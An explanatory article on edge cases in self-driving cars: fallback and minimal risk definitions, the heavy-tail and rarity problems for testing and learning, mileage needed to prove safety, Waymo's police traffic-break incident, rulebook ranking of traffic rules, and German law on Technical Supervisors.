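# Edge cases in self-driving cars and the design of safe fallbacks

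## What is an edge case, and what is a fallback?

An edge case is a situation, usually a rare one, that a self-driving car's design does not provide for. Designers prepare the car for situations they expect, such as junctions, pedestrians, rain or a lorry unloading in a bus lane. A fallback is the response that takes over when the normal trip cannot or should not continue, and it generally ends in a controlled stop. In an ordinary car, the driver is the fallback for almost anything strange, but a car with nobody at the wheel has to respond safely on its own, even to situations that nobody at the company thought of.

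Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street on a clear afternoon. Its map shows the street as open, but a trench, cones and an excavator block both lanes. Nobody announced the works. The car slows while its software searches for a way round. The software finds none that meets its safety limits, so the car pulls in to the kerb, switches on its hazard lights and stops.

The unannounced roadworks come from an example in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's reference vocabulary for the field, usually called J3016. In SAE's version, the car signals to a person elsewhere that it cannot get past, that person supplies a new path, and the car follows it to the destination. This is called remote assistance, which means the person gives information or advice while the car still does all the steering and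 braking. If no useful advice arrives, the car stops at the kerb.

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task while engaged. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the ADS is meant to work. An ODD can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The taxi's ODD is the city centre, and the trench lies inside it.

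The fallback began when the taxi stopped trying to drive down the street. Its drive to the kerb was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines as the automated response by which an ADS reaches a minimal risk condition. That condition is the stable, stopped state at the end (UN rules of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition"). Falling back is a separate capability from driving, and SAE International warns that a system able to do one may be unable to do the other. During a fallback, the car may have to drive at reduced speed, or briefly outside its ODD, to reach a place to stop.

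### Who supplies the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the middle levels matter most for fallbacks. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person supervises it continuously and remains the driver. If the system disengages, that person keeps driving.

At Level 3, the ADS does the whole driving task within its ODD. The fallback user no longer has to watch the road but must take over when the system requests it. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, requires this person to be qualified and able to drive, and to notice both the request and any obvious fault in the vehicle. After the request, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over unaided if there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they are still not Level 4 because they cannot always do this within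 their ODD.

At Level 4 the ADS must perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition itself. The maker may let a passenger take the controls, or may rule this out because a hurried handover could cause a crash. In its short descriptions of the levels, the current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states that Level 3 needs human driving after an alert or an evident malfunction, while Level 4 does not need it "to mitigate risk".

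A level records the roles that the designers gave to the person and the system, not how well either performs, so a Level 4 car that stops badly is still a Level 4 car. The levels are not a ranking either. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the taxonomy describes them as "nominal rather than ordinal", but people still treat them as a ranking.

A vehicle can also have a cruder backup that brakes it to a halt in its current path, without trying to find a good place to stop. This covers cases where a Level 3 fallback user never responds or a catastrophe disables the ADS altogether. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and assigns it to the vehicle, not to the ADS.

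### What sets off a fallback

Three kinds of event can make a fallback necessary. A part can fail, such as a radar, a tyre or the main power supply. The car can leave its ODD, for instance when snow starts to fall on a system designed for fair weather. Or the car can meet a scene it cannot handle, even though it is inside its ODD and every part is working. The taxi at the trench is an example of this third kind, which is the main subject here.

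The formal definitions hardly mention edge cases. SAE's 2021 definition of fallback lists only system failure and ODD exit. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives these reasons for ending a trip: a mechanical breakdown, an ADS failure, departure from the ODD, and a human driver who does not respond to a request. SAE's examples go further. In one, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and asks the fallback user to steer round it. The roadworks example expressly places the construction within the ODD. Yet SAE counts any driving inside the ODD without a system failure as "routine" operation, so by that definition the taxi at the trench is operating routinely.

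A self-driving car can meet a scene it cannot manage while still inside its ODD. The maker can exclude hazards it has thought of, such as roadworks, and J3016 gives an example of a motorway system whose ODD excludes roads under construction. To exclude hazards it has not thought of, the maker would have to define the ODD as every situation the system can handle, and nobody could use that definition to work out in advance where the car may safely go.

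Even when the boundary is well defined, the ADS has to determine while driving when a change in conditions has gone too far for it to continue. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its map, its other sensors and the path of the car in front. When they later fade for longer, it prompts the user to take over.

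Strange scenes can be harder for a self-driving car to detect than failed sensors or operating limits. A dead radar stops sending data, and software can directly check the time of day or whether the car is at the edge of its mapped area. A strange scene may produce no such signal, because the sensors still send data as usual, and the software may misinterpret it with full confidence and keep driving.

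### Edge cases, rare events and corner cases

Whether a situation is an edge case depends on what the car's designers prepared it for, not only on how rare the situation is. A burst tyre is rare, but engineers routinely plan for it. In another of SAE's examples, a car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Empty bags blow across roads every day, but this one is an edge case for the car if its designers never gave it a way to tell a bag from a solid obstacle. Another car may handle the same bag without trouble.

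Whether a situation is an edge case therefore depends on the design of the particular system, and a software update can stop it from being one. This is also why people argue over the label. A manufacturer that calls a situation an edge case suggests that nobody could reasonably have planned for it, and a critic may reply that any learner driver would have handled it.

A corner case is a combination of ordinary conditions. A car may easily handle low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings separately but still lose its lane when all three occur on one bend. If each condition is plotted on its own axis, the design covers a rough box, and several conditions reach their limits at once in its corners. An edge case, as the term is used here, lies outside the box, often because it involves a condition that nobody included. Testers can look for corner cases by combining the conditions already on their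 list, but they have no comparable method for finding a condition that is missing from it.

Many engineers use "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms, and SAE's list of definitions includes neither. The categories also overlap, because a combination of conditions that the designers never considered is both a corner case, by its make-up, and an edge case, by its effect on the car.

### How safe is a minimal risk condition?

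SAE's 2021 definition of a "minimal risk condition" requires a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. Its notes allow anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot. BSI's first definition, of January 2020, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, but by June of that year BSI had changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk. BSI's examples show how much acceptable outcomes can differ. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might stop where it is.

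Under the 2021 text, the minimal risk condition can vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances of the moment. The condition is a stopped state, but the text doesn't specify how safe that state must be, so it is unclear whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached it. In a January 2022 analysis on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the state the car should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, so a weak ADS does not excuse a failure to reach it.

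Smith tests the distinction between the attainable and the expected condition on three incidents. In the first, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. In the second, a blizzard blocks a narrow road for every vehicle, automated or not. In both, the best any working ADS could do is stop in the lane with the flashers on and call for help, so the attainable and expected conditions are the same. In the third, a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain. But the vehicle still runs and the shoulder is still there, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the ADS has failed to reach it.

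A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane. Smith partly accepts this comparison, but notes that engineers can design an ADS to withstand the loss of hardware, which they cannot do with people. In Smith's view, a failure of this kind does not always deserve condemnation, but it should still count as a failure.

Without the split, the definition of Level 4 is circular. A system is Level 4 if it reaches the minimal risk condition every time. If that condition is whatever state a given ADS can manage, then even a system that can only brake in its own lane qualifies. Yet a car that just stops when its user fails to respond has long been the textbook example of Level 3. The looser reading also rewards bad engineering, because a car without adequate backup power would have an easier condition to meet than a car with it.

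Smith concedes that the proposal requires someone to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle. It is hard to say which side a brake actuator belongs on, especially in a vehicle designed for automation from the start. Smith answers that J3016 already relies on such a line when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle.

A defender of the standard could also object that a vocabulary is the wrong place for a safety requirement. The 2021 edition states that it is not intended to impose requirements, and SAE International's 2026 revision states that it is "not a safety standard". That is a fair point about where a minimum safety requirement belongs, and Smith leaves open whether it should be inside J3016 or outside. But when an incident report states that a car "achieved a minimal risk condition", a reader relying on the 2021 definition still learns that the car stopped and very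 little about where.

Smith's minimum is a stop outside any active travel lane, unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it. Edge cases make this rule demanding. At the trench, the taxi is undamaged and can reach the kerb, so neither exception applies. If it had stopped in the middle of the street instead of pulling in, the ADS alone would have been responsible for failing to meet the minimum. Under SAE's 2021 wording, either stop could count as a minimal risk condition.

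## Why can the list of driving situations never be completed?

A software update can turn an edge case into an ordinary situation. Whether a company with enough test cars could find and fix every edge case depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each kind is.

### Short lists and heavy tails

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) works through two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and completes a billion miles of testing, so each test programme records about 1,000 surprises.

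Suppose there are only 100 kinds of surprises, and each kind turns up once every 100 million miles. Each kind then appears about ten times during the test, so the engineers see them all and may be able to fix them all.

Now suppose the surprises come from a list of 100,000 kinds, and each kind turns up once every 100 billion miles. Nearly all of the 1,000 surprises in the test are of different kinds, so the engineers see about 1% of the list. Even if they fix every one perfectly, the other 99% remain, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

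Before the fixes, the two cars have the same failure rate, so that rate alone cannot tell the maker which list it faces.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, many kinds of event are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Real driving probably mixes common surprises with rare ones. The common ones appear early, so the first fixes bring quick progress, which then stalls because most of the remaining surprises are too rare to show up in testing. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. The car would also need a way to detect when it was meeting a surprise.

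Nobody has measured the whole distribution. In the 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more confident in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), partly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. In one of his examples, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the sign is fixed in place, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

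Thirty yes-or-no features of a scene can combine in more than a billion ways. Most of these combinations make no difference to how the car should drive, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that do. The world also keeps changing, so new situations appear while engineers are still working through the old ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A maker can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of the list is missing without knowing what is missing. If a log holds N surprises, and N₁ of them are of kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly N₁/N.

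To see why, we can pick one surprise at random from the log and pretend it has just happened. It would be new to the engineers only if the log held no other surprise of the same kind. The chance of picking such a surprise is N₁/N.

A hypothetical fleet logs 500 surprises, 180 of which are of a kind seen only once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 180/500, or 36%. If the engineers fix every kind in the log, surprises should become about 36% as frequent as before.

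The fleet then drives the same distance again and logs about 180 surprises, all of new kinds. Suppose 150 of these are one-offs. The estimate is now 150/180, or 83%, so fixing the whole second batch removes only 17% of the remaining surprises, compared with 64% for the first round of fixes.

The estimate also works on Koopman's two lists. With 100 kinds of surprise, a log of 1,000 surprises would contain almost no one-offs, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 would be one-offs, so the estimate would be 99%, which matches the share the engineers have actually missed.

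The method assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so a new city or a first winter can make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the log. If they count "object in the road" as one kind of surprise, few kinds will appear only once, but many will if they count sofas and ladders separately. It makes sense to group surprises that a single fix would solve. The estimate also doesn't account for harm, so a confusing puddle counts the same as a child behind a bus.

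### What rarity does to a system that learns

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that trouble arises whenever dangerous situations are rare and the scenes contain a vast number of variables. They write that the shape of the distribution "is not essential", so the heavy tail may not be the root of the problem. A learning system could then fail on even a short list of situations if each were rare enough. Koopman's argument is about the number of different surprises, while Liu and Feng's is about how little a system can learn from each mile, and both problems can occur together.

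A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps. At each step, the training software uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, the average direction of change that would improve performance. In most driving, nothing dangerous happens. Liu and Feng assume that these uneventful examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but the examples still add noise.

Liu and Feng prove that when a share p of examples is safety-critical, the usual gradient estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, so engineers would need at least a million times as much data for the same precision. The proof assumes that the squared size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng expect this to hold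 roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, so the exact factor matters less than the finding that rarer critical examples lead to higher variance.

As self-driving cars become safer, the difficulty grows because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Existing techniques can help a network learn from uneven data, for instance by giving rare examples more weight. According to Liu and Feng, these techniques usually work only when there are fewer than 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one.

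One remedy is to train only on the dangerous moments, which someone must first identify. In a 2022 preprint of the paper, Liu and Feng explain that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from both success and failure. A crash recording may also contain a long harmless stretch before the danger begins.

Software that predicts danger runs into the same problem. According to *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), existing predictors tend either to be too cautious or to miss critical events. Acting on false alarms makes a car brake unnecessarily, while missing a real danger may cause a crash. Bai and colleagues propose training in stages, each with a higher concentration of critical examples than the last.

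### How many test miles would be enough?

Rarity also makes safety slow to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety without other evidence. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

The simplest calculation assumes that the test cars never have a fatal crash. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing n miles without one is Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the benchmark, a tester needs to drive so far that cars at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. This gives:

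n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R)

At the benchmark rate, R is 0.9999999891 and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure the rate to within 20% and to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The second distance gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

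| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

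The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect a difference. The cars would need to drive 215 billion miles to detect a 5% improvement.

Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic. The calculations treat the human death rate as a known constant, although it is an estimate and changes over time. In 1994, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. The formula for failure-free driving also assigns the same risk to every mile, whether on an empty suburban road or in a crowded city centre.

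When the report appeared, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it passed 275 million in July 2026.

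Passing that figure does not complete RAND's simplest test, which also requires that no deaths occur over the distance. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. The company's cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Measuring the death rate alone to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles. The fleet has driven about 3% of that, and at 200 million miles a year, the rest would take more than forty years.

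Injuries are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. Waymo's total exceeds all three of RAND's injury figures, although the comparison is rough because RAND counted injured people and Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 such vehicles per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The company argues that a difference this large becomes statistically clear much sooner than a small one, and RAND's formulas support that.

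Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the data. The analysis is good evidence that the cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these areas. The figures include crashes that edge cases caused there, but they cannot include the effects of situations or conditions that the cars have not yet faced. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. El Español reports that the company plans to reach Toronto, where winters are snowy, in 2028.

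### What happens as a fleet grows

If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver, and the chance of meeting the situation even once over that distance was about 10%.

In a later update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, the fleet meets the same situation every two and a half weeks. If the fleet drove ten times as far, it would meet the situation roughly every other day.

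As fleets grow, a poor response that could once have seemed like a one-off happens repeatedly, and police, fire crews and other drivers have to deal with it each time. The risk per mile has not changed, so growth alone does not make any single ride more dangerous.

As a fleet grows, it also meets more of the heavy tail, the many situations that are each very rare. A situation that arises once in 10 billion miles would come up about once in fifty years for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, and nobody would have much reason to prepare for it. But if there are 1,000 different situations that rare, the fleet meets one of them about twenty times a year, and almost every time it is one the fleet has never met before.

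A bigger fleet encounters surprises sooner, and the company can send each fix to every car. But companies usually grow by entering new places, where the surprises are different. Koopman's local examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and students who dash across a busy road just before lectures. The arithmetic also treats each encounter as a separate event, but a power cut can leave hundreds of cars facing dark traffic lights at once.

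### Can simulation shorten the tail?

To test strange scenes without waiting for each one to occur on the road, developers can store difficult encounters in a scenario database, replay them in simulation and vary the speeds, positions and light thousands of times. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as one supplement to road testing, though they expected uncertainty to remain. Simulation can also make each fix broader. After a car encounters a sofa in the road, engineers can simulate wardrobes, mattresses and fridges as well, and look for a fix that covers them all.

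Simulation can also estimate how often rare dangers arise. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) takes a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates the probability that it falls below a safety threshold "under standard traffic conditions". To avoid simulating millions of uneventful miles, it uses importance sampling, which generates dangerous scenes more often than they would normally occur and then adjusts the estimate to account for the extra dangerous scenes.

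Liu and Feng report that importance sampling becomes very inefficient when scenes are complex. Many methods can handle only short stretches of driving with a few moving objects. In earlier work, Liu and Feng helped develop an alternative that trains the simulated vehicles around the test car to make hostile manoeuvres, and learns only from the safety-critical moments. They report that variance dropped dramatically, which eases the training problem caused by how rare those moments are.

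These methods still need a model of what can happen on the road. If the model gives a situation zero probability, the simulator will never produce it. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". That claim is too strong for corner cases, which a simulator can produce without anyone imagining them first, but the objection is much harder to answer for objects or behaviours the simulator cannot represent.

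By 2026, developers could also use generative AI to create training scenes. Koopman bets that this will help with some edge cases that are unusual combinations, but that it won't be enough, because the generator's output still depends on the statistics of its data.

Finding an edge case and supplying examples of it may not correct a car's behavior. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the path from sensors to driving decisions, makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but this explanation is speculation.

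If a car passes a million generated scenes without a failure, engineers learn that it copes with the kinds of scene the generator produces. They can't use that result to estimate how often the car will meet other kinds, because the Good–Turing method works only on a sample from real roads. To test the generator itself, they could check how many of the fleet's next hundred surprises already had a close match in the scenario library. If forty had none, the library would be missing about 40% of the surprises that the fleet currently meets.

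Koopman argues that a maker can be acceptably safe without catching every edge case, as long as it catches enough of them for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks the industry is easily a decade from that point, if it can get there at all. Waymo's injury figures seriously challenge that view for the streets where its cars already drive, but they are much weaker evidence about how the cars would handle new conditions, such as a first winter in Toronto.

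## What does a car face when no traffic rule gives an answer?

A car can detect every object in a scene correctly and still have no usable instruction. Lawmakers write traffic rules for common situations. In a rare one, no rule may apply, two rules may conflict, obeying a rule may cause harm, or a person with authority may suspend a rule.

### Silence, conflict, harm and authority

Suppose a lorry has spilled its load in the middle of a two-way street and left a gap one car wide. Cars wait at both ends. No sign or rule gives either side priority, so drivers settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the motoring site InsideEVs, Hogan describes driving as social behaviour for this reason. When traffic lights fail or a tree blocks the road, people improvise an order.

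When an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a car at a red light, one rule requires the driver to make way and another forbids crossing the stop line. If there is no room to pull aside, the driver cannot obey both. Some traffic codes rank the two duties, while others leave the choice to the driver.

Obeying a rule can also cause harm. For example, a fallen tree might block a lane that a solid line separates from oncoming traffic. A driver who respects the line must wait behind the tree, perhaps just past a bend where the next driver may not see the stopped car in time. A driver who sees the tree too late to brake will hit it if they stay inside the line.

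A police officer can suspend a rule, for instance by waving cars through a red light. Traffic codes usually rank the officer's signal above the light, so the car does have a rule to follow. But it is hard for the car to recognise the order, work out what it covers and determine when it ends.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The California Highway Patrol uses traffic breaks, which no road sign announces, to clear stretches of freeway. According to Hogan, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, and nobody may pass it.

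On Friday 6 November 2026, officers held back traffic on northbound Interstate 280, in the San Francisco area, to clear debris, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved a cruiser into the gap. Several officers used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. In Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the Waymo is less hesitant and speeds past stopped vehicles.

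The CHP said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the event. California had adopted rules in April that let police cite the company itself, but Potter knew of no citation. Five days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, mainly because other Waymo cars had driven into construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

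These press accounts do not establish what went wrong in the software. It may have classified the patrol cars as slow traffic. It may have identified them as police but had no rule for treating their movements as an order to stay behind. Or it may have had such a rule but given it lower priority than making progress. Each fault would need a different fix.

An officer's order can also remain in force after the car loses sight of the officer. In May, a Waymo stopped correctly at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead was clear, the car drove on without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the incident and reports Waymo's finding that the software had not fully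 maintained the order while the officer was out of view. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November, the day of the traffic break, and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Why more detailed rules do not close the gap

Lawmakers could write one rule for traffic breaks and another for hidden officers, but more questions would follow. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer's diversion leads to a highway that the car may not use. Such exceptions can have exceptions of their own. A car must stop at red unless an officer waves it on, but it must still stop if the officer is an impostor or a pedestrian is still crossing. These conditions can combine in as many ways as the features of a scene,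 so nobody can list every exception either.

Traffic laws usually cover situations that have no specific rule by imposing open-ended duties. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. German traffic law requires constant caution. Duties like these apply in every situation, including ones that no legislator imagined, but a programmer cannot put "reasonable" or "due care" into code without deciding what the words require.

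A fixed passing gap, such as 1.5 metres, would be easier to program but would sometimes be wrong. It may be too small beside a child wobbling on a bicycle, and in a narrow street it could leave a car stuck for an hour behind a bicycle leant against a wall. A court can weigh such details after the event, but the car has to choose a gap while it is moving.

Local driving customs add to the difficulty. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", a habit of turning left across oncoming traffic the moment the light goes green, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Oncoming drivers have priority, so a self-driving car that copies the habit breaks the law. If it doesn't expect other drivers to make the turn, it may have to brake hard or may hit someone. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes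 Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco as saying that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context".

### Ranking the rules

Even if the list of rules stays incomplete, designers can specify which known rule a car should break when it cannot satisfy them all. Censi and colleagues developed a method for this at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Their method, called a rulebook, is a ranked set of rules.

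Each rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, which includes how everyone else in the scene moves. A score of 0 means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. No outcome is forbidden, because sometimes every option is bad.

The scores are graded because the method assumes that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. If a speed rule scored 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that had to exceed the limit for one second would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a crash can still improve its score by braking as hard as it can.

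Designers can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave a pair unranked. Mathematicians call such a ranking a preorder, which is like a partial order except that it allows ties.

To compare plan x with plan y, we look at every rule that x violates more than y does. Plan x is at least as good as y if each of those violations has a higher-ranked rule that favours x. In symbols, where r(x) is the score of plan x under rule r:

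for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If this holds in one direction only, one plan is better. If it holds in neither direction, the plans are incomparable.

### Two plans at a fallen tree

Suppose a fallen tree covers part of a lane, and a car approaches slowly enough to choose its path. In plan A, it squeezes past inside the lane, 0.4 metres from the branches. In plan B, it crosses the solid line for three seconds and keeps well clear. The oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook has three rules:

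| Rule and how it is scored | Plan A: stay in the lane | Plan B: cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (energy of impact) | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross the line (seconds across it) | 0 | 3 |
| Keep 1 metre from obstacles (metres short) | 0.6 | 0 |

The designers have ranked the collision rule above the other two and have not ranked those two against each other.

Plan A does worse than Plan B on clearance. It could make up for that only by doing better on a higher-ranked rule, but the only such rule is the collision rule, on which both plans score 0. Plan B does worse than Plan A on the line rule and can't make up for it for the same reason. The plans are therefore incomparable.

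The car chooses plan B if the designers rank clearance above the line, and plan A if they rank the line above clearance. If a branch sticks out so far that the car would hit it under plan A, the car chooses plan B regardless of that ranking, because the collision rule ranks above both.

Censi and colleagues give a larger version of this example, with four rules and four paths. They consider the incomplete ranking useful because it lets developers settle details that the specification's writers do not care about. Ideally, they say, national regulations based on public discussion would set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would then complete the order. If a car still encounters an incomparable pair while driving, its software can at least detect it by running the comparison above in both directions.

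A missing rule gives no such warning. Suppose a car with the same three rules comes to a traffic break. Driving through a gap between the patrol cars causes no collision, crosses no solid line and keeps a metre of clearance, so it scores 0 on every rule. Waiting behind them also scores 0, so the two plans tie. But a working car also needs a rule that favours making progress, and that rule would make it choose the gap, which is the wrong choice. It is unknown whether anything like this happened on Interstate 280.

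Engineers can add the missing rule later, but this is risky. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every clear preference already in a rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A rule about staying behind police cars would have to rank high to be useful, so the guarantee would not cover it, and adding it could reverse choices that engineers have already tested.

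A complete ranking can also be wrong. Waymo recalled its whole fleet after seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026. According to the recall filing, as reported by Freedom Bunker, the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Some rankings also need a moral defence. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. But the higher-ranked rule always takes precedence, even when the options' scores on it differ only slightly. The car would therefore accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight scrape that would be its own fault. A regulator could reject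 this ranking and still use the method.

### What the law supplies as a default

The general duties of care are one default, since they apply to road users in every situation. They point towards slowing down and leaving room, but they do not specify a manoeuvre.

Germany has a more specific default for driverless cars that operate within officially approved areas. Under section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, introduced by the government bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk state. It must then send a person called the Technical Supervisor proposed manoeuvres for continuing the trip and the data needed to assess them. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the automated driving, but does not have to watch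 the trip continuously.

If a tree blocked the whole lane, the car would stop, switch on its hazard lights and propose crossing the solid line. The supervisor would study the data and contact any passengers. If the supervisor approved, the car would drive itself round the tree. The German Act also requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and return to a minimal risk state.

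These duties remain part of the Act. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) changed section 1e only to accept EU type approval or a comparable approval as an alternative to the national operating permit. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 with changes of its own, but those changes, listed in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), do not concern section 1e. The Bundesregierung's later proposal to reduce bureaucracy in transport, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would amend the Road Traffic Act again.

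The German minimal risk state is more demanding than SAE's 2021 minimal risk condition, which only has to reduce the risk. Germany's 2021 bill originally described a state that gave other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. A Bundestag committee reworded this as a standstill at the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, and added the safety of the car's occupants.

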